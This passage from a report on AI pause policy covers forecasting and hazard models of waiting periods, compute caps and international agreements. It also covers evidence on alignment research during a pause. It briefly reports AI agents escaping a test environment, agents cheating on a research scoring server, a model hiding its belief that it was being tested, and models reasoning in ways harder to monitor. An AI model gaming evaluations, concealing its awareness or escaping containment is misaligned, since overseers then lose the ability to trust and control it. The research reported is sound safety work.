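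*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments and experiments need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon. For example, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, but only eightfold at half the growth rate.

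The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. The assumption rules out AI improving itself ever faster through better software, without more chips. If that can happen, slower growth in compute would slow AI down by less than the model predicts.

### How a rule becomes a delay

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) allows for that kind of self-improvement. It simulates a leading AI company as a loop:

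1. The company has researchers, AI models that help them, and compute for experiments and training.
2. The models take over more of the coding. Later they also improve at what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results.
3. Better research produces better software, and better software combined with more training compute produces stronger models.
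4. Stronger models do more and better research, which starts the loop again.

A rule changes one part of this loop. A waiting period temporarily keeps the newest models out of the research, and a compute cap reduces the number of experiments. The delay is how much later the simulated company reaches a milestone with the rule than without it. Many inputs are uncertain, so the group runs the simulation with many different settings and reports the median.

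It uses two main milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researchers and can do all AI research by itself. At that point, a company would prefer its AI researchers alone to the world's best human team without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Rule | Median delay |
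|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pre-training, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | About 2 weeks for the Superhuman AI Researcher, about 4 weeks for the Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months for the Superhuman AI Researcher, about 3.5 to 5 months for the Top-Expert-Dominating AI |

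In the model, a six-week delay gains only two or three days, about 6 per cent of its length. This is very close to AI Impacts' description of a laboratory that catches up. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments, refining existing AI models and using them to write code, so pre-training benefits from six more weeks of software improvements when it starts. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

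A two-week wait would gain more than a six-week halt because it applies again to every new model. Suppose a company builds four models in a row, each of which doubles the speed of research. Without the wait, the rounds of research take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 weeks. With it, the company spends the first two weeks of each round using the previous model, which is half as fast. In those two weeks, it does as much research as it would have done in one week with the new model, so each round takes a week longer. After four rounds, the company is four weeks behind.

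These numbers are invented and chosen to give results near the group's medians. In this example, the waiting period lengthens the first round by only 8 per cent but the last by two-thirds. The faster AI improves itself, the more a fixed wait slows it down. A single six-week halt doesn't have this growing effect, because it happens only once and, in this example, before the fastest progress begins.

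A compute cap takes effect immediately. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. That is several times the delay from Amodei's waiting period, but the cap is also much more drastic, since the company in their example spends 64 per cent of its compute on such research.

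### How far to trust these estimates

Lifland describes the medians for the 60- to 90-day wait as highly uncertain, with wide distributions around them. The group bases some of the model's settings on data and the rest on intuitive guesses. The estimate also generously assumes that the waiting period covers every small improvement to an AI model. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid some of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

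Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, which gives some support to the AI Futures figure. Superintelligence is a later milestone than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so its delay should be somewhat longer, and it is. But both estimates depend on assumptions about how AI speeds up AI research, and if those assumptions are wrong in similar ways, the estimates could agree and still be wrong.

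In December 2025 the group's model put the full automation of coding in about 2032. By November 2026 all the forecasters who wrote the timelines update expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress substantially. METR's report was the largest single reason for the shift to earlier dates. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied.

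The estimated delay may be accurate even if the forecast dates are wrong. It is the difference between two simulations, one with the rule and one without, which share many errors. These partly cancel, as errors in emission inventories do when one year is subtracted from another. But the delay depends heavily on how quickly AI accelerates its own development, which the forecasters had underestimated. If they are still underestimating it, a waiting period kept in force throughout could delay the later milestones by a larger multiple of its own length than estimated.

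The people who calculated the delays in the table consider all of them too short. Lifland welcomes the 60- to 90-day waiting period but would make it longer, and he values the 14-day version partly as practice. Larsen and Dean think even the year gained by a compute cap would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control. They would use that year to set up a more lasting arrangement, such as Plan A or Plan S. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

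## Mathematical models of when an AI pause lowers risk

Gan's model addresses whether the world would be safer when a delayed milestone came, which can't be determined just from knowing that a rule would delay it by four weeks or five months. Its main result for pauses is an inequality showing that a pause lowers total risk if the learning during it removes more future danger than the waiting adds. Disagreements about pauses are often about the size of one of those two amounts.

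### One company without rivals

The model covers the "takeoff period", which runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the software engineering in AI research, to the Top-Expert-Dominating AI described earlier. It has five parts:

1. The company's compute doubles every six months, whatever else happens. At full speed, half goes to research on capabilities, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.
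2. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Its speed is the productivity of research times the square root of the compute spent on it, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Better models help with the research, so productivity also rises tenfold along the way.
3. Safety knowledge, *S*, grows every month, and grows faster if more compute goes to safety research. It multiplies every later hazard by e<sup>−*S*</sup>, so adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger.
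4. The hazard in any month combines the state hazard of the current model with the step hazard of moving to a stronger one:

   *hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e<sup>−S</sup>*

5. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is *P* = 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>.

At full speed the period lasts 18 months and *H* is 1.386, which corresponds to a probability of 75 per cent. The company takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point in capability and 3 more to reach the end. Three-quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months.

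Nobody has measured these inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and says that they describe a scenario and are not estimates. The learning rate has the weakest basis. The group judged that if outside assessors capped each company's risk, the probability would fall to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates the learning rate that would produce the fall, which is 0.086 a month. At that rate, each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger.

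Using the model as evidence that pauses work would be circular, because its learning rate comes from an assumption that about a year of restraint would greatly reduce the risk. The model is still useful for testing which assumptions matter and how changing them affects the results.

### The condition for a pause to help

Suppose the company stops for a while and then carries on exactly as it would have done, at the same speed at every level of capability. For now, ignore the chips that pile up in the meantime. Three quantities matter:

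- *w* is the hazard per month of standing still with the current model.
- *A* is all the hazard that still lies ahead.
- *m* is the safety knowledge that people gain per month of pause.

A month's pause adds about *w* to the cumulative hazard. It also shrinks everything that comes later by a fraction of about *m*, which saves about *mA*. The pause therefore lowers the risk only if

*mA > w*

In a longer pause, the danger of waiting also shrinks as people learn. After *t* months it is *w*e<sup>−*mt*</sup>, and over a pause of *d* months it adds up to *w*(1 − e<sup>−*md*</sup>)/*m*. The saving afterwards is *A*(1 − e<sup>−*md*</sup>). Taking one from the other gives

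*change in H = −(mA − w) × (1 − e<sup>−md</sup>)/m*

The last fraction is always positive, so the length of the pause affects how much the risk changes but not whether it goes up or down. If nobody learns anything, *m* is zero and the change is *w* times *d*.

For example, suppose *H* is 1.386 at full speed, and the company has already run 0.186 of it, so *A* is 1.2. Standing still costs 0.02 a month. A 12-month pause then has these effects:

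| Learning per month, *m* | Hazard added by waiting | Hazard removed afterwards | New *H* | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 1.626 | 80% |
| 0.0167 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.386 | 75% |
| 0.086 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.763 | 53% |

The middle row is the break-even rate, 0.02 divided by 1.2. With these hazards, a company that learns more slowly than this rate would do better to keep going. If later models were more dangerous but the current one were not, *A* would be larger and the break-even rate lower.

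Many people think 75 per cent is far too high. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If every hazard in the example is ten times smaller, *A* and *w* both shrink tenfold, so the break-even rate stays the same. The probability then starts at 13 per cent, and the pause either raises it to 15 per cent or cuts it to 7 per cent. Someone who expects a small risk has less to gain from a pause, but the small risk is no reason to think a pause would increase it.

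When the pause begins matters much more. In Gan's scenario, the Automated Coder itself is not very dangerous (*w* is 0.00235 a month), and nearly all the danger comes later. A pause at that point passes the test if people learn at just 2 per cent of the assumed rate. As *w* rises and *A* shrinks, people must learn faster for a pause to pass. By month 15.9, even the full assumed rate is too slow, and a pause starting then raises the risk.

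### When the chips pile up

In Gan's model, the compute overhang that critics of pauses worry about makes an early pause safer. A company that waits a year will have four times as much compute when it restarts, so it can do research twice as fast.

Crossing the capability levels faster reduces the state hazard, which builds up each month, but in this model it doesn't change the step hazard. After a 12-month pause at the start, the company crosses the first levels in half the usual time and the last ones in about three-quarters of the usual time, so it finishes only 5.2 months late.

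To isolate this effect, Gan sets learning to zero and adjusts the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 per cent risk. The year of waiting adds only 0.028 to *H*, because the first model is fairly safe, while faster progress afterwards subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 per cent, even without learning.

The pause raises the risk if the company starts it after month 12.8, because the company then spends the year with a much more dangerous model. Starting at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the benefit of a pause at the start falls to 2.3 points and the turning point moves to month 30.

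All of this depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. Doubling the speed then doubles the step hazard per month but halves the number of months, and the two cancel out. If step hazard rose with the square of speed, doubling the speed would make each month four times as dangerous and the same climb twice as dangerous overall. In Gan's scenario, the pause in which nothing was learned would then raise the probability to about 78 per cent instead of lowering it to 70. The benefit disappears once the exponent on speed reaches roughly 1.6.

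Rushing probably makes each step more dangerous, because people have less time to test one model before using it to build the next, and less time to notice that something has gone wrong. But some of the danger may come from training a model whose properties nobody knows, and that danger would be the same whenever the training happened. Nobody has data that could settle the exponent relating hazard to speed. Gan accepts that his result fails if hazard rises fast enough with speed, and notes that the AI Futures Project expects compute left idle under an agreement to lead to a very fast takeoff afterwards.

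A rule about how the pause ends could avoid much of the problem. After a year, the company would have four times as much compute, so it could repeat its original path by using an eighth of it for capabilities research instead of half. If it spends the pause on safety and then restarts at the old pace, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls to 15 per cent. If it uses half its compute for capabilities research after a similar pause, the probability is about 20 per cent, because faster progress leaves fewer months for safety research.

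### What the freed compute does

Gan compares the AI Futures Project's one-year full stop, in which all compute goes to customers, with a one-year pause in which the compute freed from capabilities research goes to safety research. The first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 12 percentage points and the second by 55.

He repeated the comparison under ten different assumptions about safety research. In some, the research is either more productive or less productive than in the main scenario. In others, half of what people learn stops being useful as models improve, or some of the safety work also makes models more capable. The pause with safety research lowers the risk in all ten, by 21 to 68 points. The smallest fall comes when safety research is a quarter as productive as he first assumed, and the largest when it becomes more productive as the total amount of compute grows.

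These falls depend less on extra compute than they may seem to. Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has steeply diminishing returns. Moving compute from capabilities research to safety research gives safety research 11 times as much compute but makes learning only 2.16 times as fast. Sending all compute to customers halves the learning rate. The difference between these two learning rates is still enough to produce a fall of 55 points rather than 12.

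The other proposals for slowing AI do worse when safety research is weak. Each rule in the table delays progress by at most about a year in the main scenario. The figures are percentage-point changes in the probability of catastrophe, and a plus sign means the rule increases it.

| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
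| Pause, freed compute to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Compute quotas | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Age limit on models used in research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.9 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | – |

The age limit does badly because it slows the company most near the end of the period, when its models are improving fastest, so the extra months come when the models are most dangerous. Gan's main scenario uses a lag of 21 months, so the result is weak evidence about Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The risk ceiling has a related problem when safety research is weak, because the company has to slow down so much to stay under the ceiling that a lower monthly hazard adds up over many more months. Gan simulated only one way of complying with a ceiling, and a company could choose a better one.

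The effect of the early pauses on risk keeps the same sign even in the last column, but that depends on the disputed assumption about speed. Without that assumption, the case for early pauses depends on the learning rate. This model can't establish whether companies would use the time to learn, which requires evidence about the companies themselves.

### A rival that keeps going

The analysis so far covers one company with no rival behind it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country whose AI is six months behind and advances both through the country's own research and by copying the leader.

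If the leader stops, you might expect the follower to draw level in six months. It takes longer because there is less and less to copy as the gap closes. Suppose that copying contributes *u* times as much to the follower's progress as its own research does, and that its own research runs at a steady rate. Then

*catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u*

With *u* equal to 4 and a lead of six months, the catch-up time is about 12 months. The AI Futures Project had already guessed both the lead and the catch-up time, and Gan used a fuller version of the model to infer from them that copying provides 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The calculation shows that the two guesses are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies depend that much on copying.

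In this scenario, the leading country can pause alone for 12 months without being overtaken. If it works on safety during that time, the probability of a global catastrophe is 29 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in an all-out race. If both countries pause, the probability falls to 27 per cent after 12 months, 7 per cent after 24, and 2.3 per cent after 36.

These reductions depend heavily on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach the end of the takeoff period also makes the other's AI harmless, perhaps by using its own AI for defence. If both countries instead continue to the end, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent, and a 24-month pause by both leaves it at 79 per cent. A safe American model would then offer little protection against a dangerous Chinese one, unless the Chinese developers also used what the Americans had learned.

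Some domestic rules can raise global risk when a rival is racing. The risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own models, but it slows the leader near the end and lets the follower draw close while both have very capable AI. Global risk rises from 80 to 97 per cent as a result.

### How long an agreement can hold

When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower then secretly breaks the agreement, it can catch up faster than it could have at the start, an effect Gan calls the agreement's clock.

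He models the choice between keeping and breaking the agreement as a game with four possible payoffs for each country. Each country gets 1.0 in an all-out race and 2.5 if both respect the pause. If one cheats while the other keeps waiting, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors detect the cheating before the cheater catches up, the other country restarts development and both get the race payoff of 1.0.

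Cheating yields less than honesty, which yields 2.5, if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent, because 3.2 − 0.32 × 2.2 is about 2.5. If findings arrive at random at a rate of *r* a month and inspectors have *W* months, the chance of catching the cheat is 1 − e<sup>−*rW*</sup>, so *r* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *W*. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, and at Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, neither will pay for a rate above 0.0556. The agreement can therefore hold only if the inspectors have at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89, months.

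| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings per month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden would outweigh the agreement's benefits to the countries. Plan A includes a five-year pause, so on these numbers it would need better terms.

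How long the agreement holds depends on several assumptions. If both countries commit to the same safety research and can check that the other is doing it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting at all. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, cooperation ends earlier, at month 10.9. Compute that doubles every three months instead of six has the same effect. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would remove the time limit, because growth in chips shortens the catch-up time.

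An agreement is also harder to reach when the rivals are closely matched. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and does not need to copy would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. No agreement could begin between such countries unless monitoring were cheaper. If the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, as Parrack argues, the two are not yet that closely matched, but an agreement would be easier to reach before they are.

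The exact dates are not very reliable because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. The minimum level of monitoring also deters cheating only on average, and a country that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Few governments would accept that risk to their security. Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, even though a leader that waited out the full 36 months in the same scenario would still finish first. If a temporary lead gives a country no real power, the temptation to cheat is weaker than Gan assumes.

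The game also assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, half the 80 per cent used in the rest of the paper. With the higher figure, a country that discovers cheating is better off doing nothing, because restarting the race would probably kill everyone, so its threat to restart is not credible. After six months of safety research, the race is safer and the threat works, but time runs out soon afterwards, so the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

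### Danger from time and danger from progress

Economists had already drawn a similar distinction to the one between state and step hazard, for technology as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) begin by observing that stopping technological development is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. A world that stopped inventing things today would still have nuclear weapons and face some risk from them every year.

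Suppose a civilisation has to pass through ten levels of technology, each with a 0.1 per cent risk of destruction a year. If it spends 20 years at each level, its total risk of destruction is about 18 per cent. If it moves twice as fast, the risk falls to just under 10 per cent. If it stops for good at any level, it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. Faster growth can also bring forward technical solutions to the danger, and it makes people richer and so willing to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

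This reasoning applies to risk that builds up with time. Risk that comes from progress, such as a dangerous experiment, is much the same whether the experiment happens this year or next. Faster progress leaves the total amount of this kind of risk unchanged unless the risk per year rises more than proportionally with speed. Whether compute overhang is harmful depends on the same assumption. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) accept that acceleration can raise risk when policy fails badly enough.

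Their result is a good argument against stopping technology permanently, but a weaker one against pausing frontier AI for a year. Their model covers growth across the whole economy, whereas a pause would stop one kind of research and could let safety research continue. If today's AI is far less dangerous than what comes next, a year at today's level adds little risk. The argument against a pause is stronger if safety research can't advance without more capable models, because the pause would then stop that research too.

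McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that a safe superintelligence might protect people from engineered pandemics and other threats, so delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is a larger danger than those threats, and to raise it otherwise.

The pause condition gives a rough idea of how large these other risks would have to be to cancel the benefit of a pause. They add to the risk of waiting, so *mA* must now exceed *w* plus the monthly hazard from everything else that AI would prevent. In the earlier example, with *m* at 0.086, the other risks would need to reach about 8 per cent a month, which is implausible. But if the total risk from AI is only 1.4 per cent, about 1 per cent a *year* is enough. The size of the AI risk therefore helps determine whether a pause lowers total risk, which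 it didn't when AI was the only danger.

### What delay costs people alive now

A delay could be fatal for someone who is old or ill, even if it makes the world safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what timing would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

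He first compares building it now with never building it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, building it increases the average lifespan if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

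That figure doesn't count against a pause, because the choice leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year until superintelligence arrives. A year's delay then increases the average lifespan if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.6 percentage points from a starting risk of 75 per cent, or about 2.2 points from a starting risk of 10 per cent. Gan's pause with safety research meets both thresholds. Even when safety research is a quarter as productive as he first assumed, a 75 per cent risk falls by 21 points, and a 10 per cent risk would fall by about 4.

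In Bostrom's own models with safety progress, the best choice is also often some delay, typically less than ten years. The delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if it barely improves. When the starting risk is extremely high and safety work achieves nothing, the best choice is never to build the AI.

People would not all choose the same date. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people with hard lives have less to lose, so they would tend to choose earlier dates. Anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to wait longer, since a catastrophe would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he explained that he had also planned to work out the timing that minimises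 existential risk, but set it aside because of the paper's length.

Binder (2021) concluded in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks with AI than humanity as a whole should. Better safety methods might therefore lead them to launch sooner, so spreading those methods would not always lower the overall risk.

### Pausing late, and pausing badly

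Gan's main scenario favours pausing at the start of the takeoff period, whereas Bostrom prefers to move quickly until AI is capable enough to be dangerous, then pause briefly before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after that point, because researchers can study the dangerous model itself and use it to help them, and to slow down later as they run out of easy problems. In many of his examples, the best pause at this stage lasts between a few months and a few years.

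The Gan model can reproduce some of this. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what people learned earlier is no longer useful by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning of the takeoff period to month 9.2. But the gain is small, since the late pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points and the early one by 44.8. Either assumption by itself makes almost no difference.

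The bigger disagreement is about how dangerous it is to have a very capable model and not release it. At the end of Gan's scenario, standing still carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, so even a short pause would be reckless. Bostrom places most of the danger at the moment of launch. In one variation, he doubles the death rate during the pause to 1 in 20 a year, which is still less than a hundredth of Gan's figure. Part of the difference is that the AI in Gan's scenario stays in use during a pause, while the AI in Bostrom's has not yet been deployed. A late pause therefore makes sense only if a company can keep the AI contained while studying it. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July is a reason to doubt that companies can do this.

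Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Poor rules could reduce safety work to formal compliance, or push research into the military or towards less careful countries. Governments might build oppressive powers to enforce the pause. The other risks he lists are compute overhang and the possibility that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban.

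Several of these fit the pause condition. Box-ticking lowers *m*, and moving research to less careful developers raises all later hazard. Others, such as an oppressive government, are harms that a calculation of catastrophe risk would leave out. The last two, an overhang and a permanent ban, can't both result from the same pause, because an overhang does its damage when the pause ends and a permanent ban never ends. A fixed end date makes a permanent ban less likely but an overhang more likely.

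## Evidence on whether the time would be used

Gan had to assume how fast people would learn during a pause. Researchers have argued about this since 2023, mostly over whether anyone can do useful alignment research without new, stronger models to study.

### Do researchers need new models?

Nora Belrose, who then led research at the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI into how models work internally, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would hold back alignment research. She argued that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers have to try an idea, see how the AI misbehaves and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to testing ideas on GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She also considered alignment and capabilities research almost inseparable, so halting one would hold back the other.

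Belrose takes her historical evidence from the period before OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. Belrose thinks they achieved very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has said that its efforts failed. Belrose expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment refutes them.

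Those years are a poor guide to a pause, because researchers then had no general models, whereas in a pause they would keep the ones they have. The theorists may also have failed because the problem is hard, which would not be a reason to go faster. And at least one of the toy experiments produced a useful method. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, trained simulated robots and game-playing AIs on people's judgements of their behaviour. Belrose's main example of successful alignment is the same method applied to language models. It took larger language models to show how useful the method was, which supports her argument.

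Amodei agrees with her about 2023. He writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying the dangers of AI in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment.

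Someone could accept most of Belrose's argument and still hold a view close to Amodei's. If researchers need good models to study, they have much better ones now than in 2023. Her argument would then imply that researchers would learn quickly at the start of a pause, then more slowly as they ran out of things to learn from those models.

Lifland's view that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown contradicts Amodei less than it seems to, because a greatly reduced risk can still be large. At the learning rate Gan assumes, and ignoring any danger from waiting, two years would cut a 75 per cent risk to 16 per cent, and cutting it to 1 per cent would take nearly five. Lifland and Amodei could therefore agree about the speed of research and still want very different amounts of time.

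EleutherAI, Amodei and the AI Futures Project all have interests in the answer. EleutherAI builds and studies openly available models, work that strict AI rules might limit. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of the company's actions, including $500 billion of compute deals and a revised safety policy that drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answers that the deals are ordinary business and that the company needed the flexibility. He also lists decisions that cost it money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Still, a year or two of slower progress would conflict with his business much less than a decade would. The AI Futures Project sells no AI, but its reputation depends on its forecasts that very powerful and dangerous AI is close.

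### Five days of very fast progress

Anthropic has come closest to measuring the speed of alignment research on a fixed problem. In an experiment it published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The weak teacher stands in for humans who will one day have to supervise an AI more capable than they are. The score is the share of the gap between teacher and student that the training recovers:

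*performance gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's full potential − teacher's result)*

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the student could get 80 but gets 75 after the weak teaching, the score is 0.75. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that each copy of Claude got its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, a shared forum and access to a server that scored its attempts. The copies reached a score of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work.

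They did this without any new frontier model to study, which counts against the idea that research must stagnate during a pause. But the gains shrank on tasks further from the original one. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that, on problems the agents had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still about twice the score of the best human-tuned method. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

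Anyone who took 0.97 as a measure of safety progress would have been badly wrong within weeks. The agents also cheated on the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated. Anthropic's technical report concludes that the main obstacle in alignment research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If so, AI could run experiments throughout a pause, but people would first have to build tests that the agents can't game.

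In August the company moved on to failures that are easier to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes how its researchers had Claude train other models to reduce ten of these failures. The human comparison group had 28 people, each with at least a year of technical experience in AI safety and a published paper on the failure in question. But leading laboratories may have stronger researchers with more time and resources.

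The agents made progress on all ten failures, but nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. This matters because companies would resume that sort of training as soon as a pause ended. The researchers also checked for damage to a model's other abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

### New findings from old models

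Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and they have learned a good deal from models that already exist. A model's internal state consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn these into text with two copies of the model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

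Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three models the team tried, from the small Claude Haiku 3.5 to the much stronger Opus 4.6. This is some evidence that the approach carries over to stronger models, although the team had to train a new pair for each. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a convincing one may still be wrong.

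Some tools for studying models improve within months. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. It averages measurements from many places in a text, some of which are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the measurements into clusters and mostly discarded the bad ones. Their version picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They ask readers to treat the result like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

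Work on existing models can also show that earlier safety results were wrong. "Unlearning" methods are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models on which other researchers had used these methods to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Belrose feared that this kind of correction would stop during a pause, but this one needed no new frontier model.

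A more ambitious reversal gives her some support. Researchers once found a neuron in an old image model, InceptionV1, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cases like this convinced many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together because they run out of room. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now attributes the mixing to flaws in the model's design and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, he finds that 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. If he is right, researchers spent years building on a mistake that newer designs helped to expose.

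### Methods that wear out

The written reasoning of AI models is becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A safety method can therefore lose some of its value with the next model, even if researchers retain everything they have learned.

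Supporters of a pause can argue from this that researchers will never catch up while companies keep changing the models. Belrose could answer that if companies had stopped at GPT-5.6 Sol, researchers might have spent the time perfecting a method that was about to become less useful.

Anthropic's interpretability team has responded by concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's update of 3 December. For years it had aimed at a complete account of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on such tools. But the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team also moved from full explanation to practical problems during 2025, according to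 Smith and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Those time scales fit Amodei's year or two better than a pause of a few weeks, which would end before most of this work was expected to be useful. But they are the team's expectations of when the research will be useful, and a useful monitor would be far from enough to make a superintelligence safe.

A weak supervisor can also miss errors that only a stronger model makes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where the stronger model is confidently wrong in the weaker model's blind spots. Average accuracy can hide these errors, because a model that gets 95 per cent of questions right looks safe even if the other 5 per cent are all of a kind its supervisor can't judge. Tests of four training methods suggest that variance in the stronger model's confidence could give an early warning. Researchers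 working only with today's models could refine such warnings, but they couldn't know which blind spots will matter in the next model.

### Safeguards nobody had switched on

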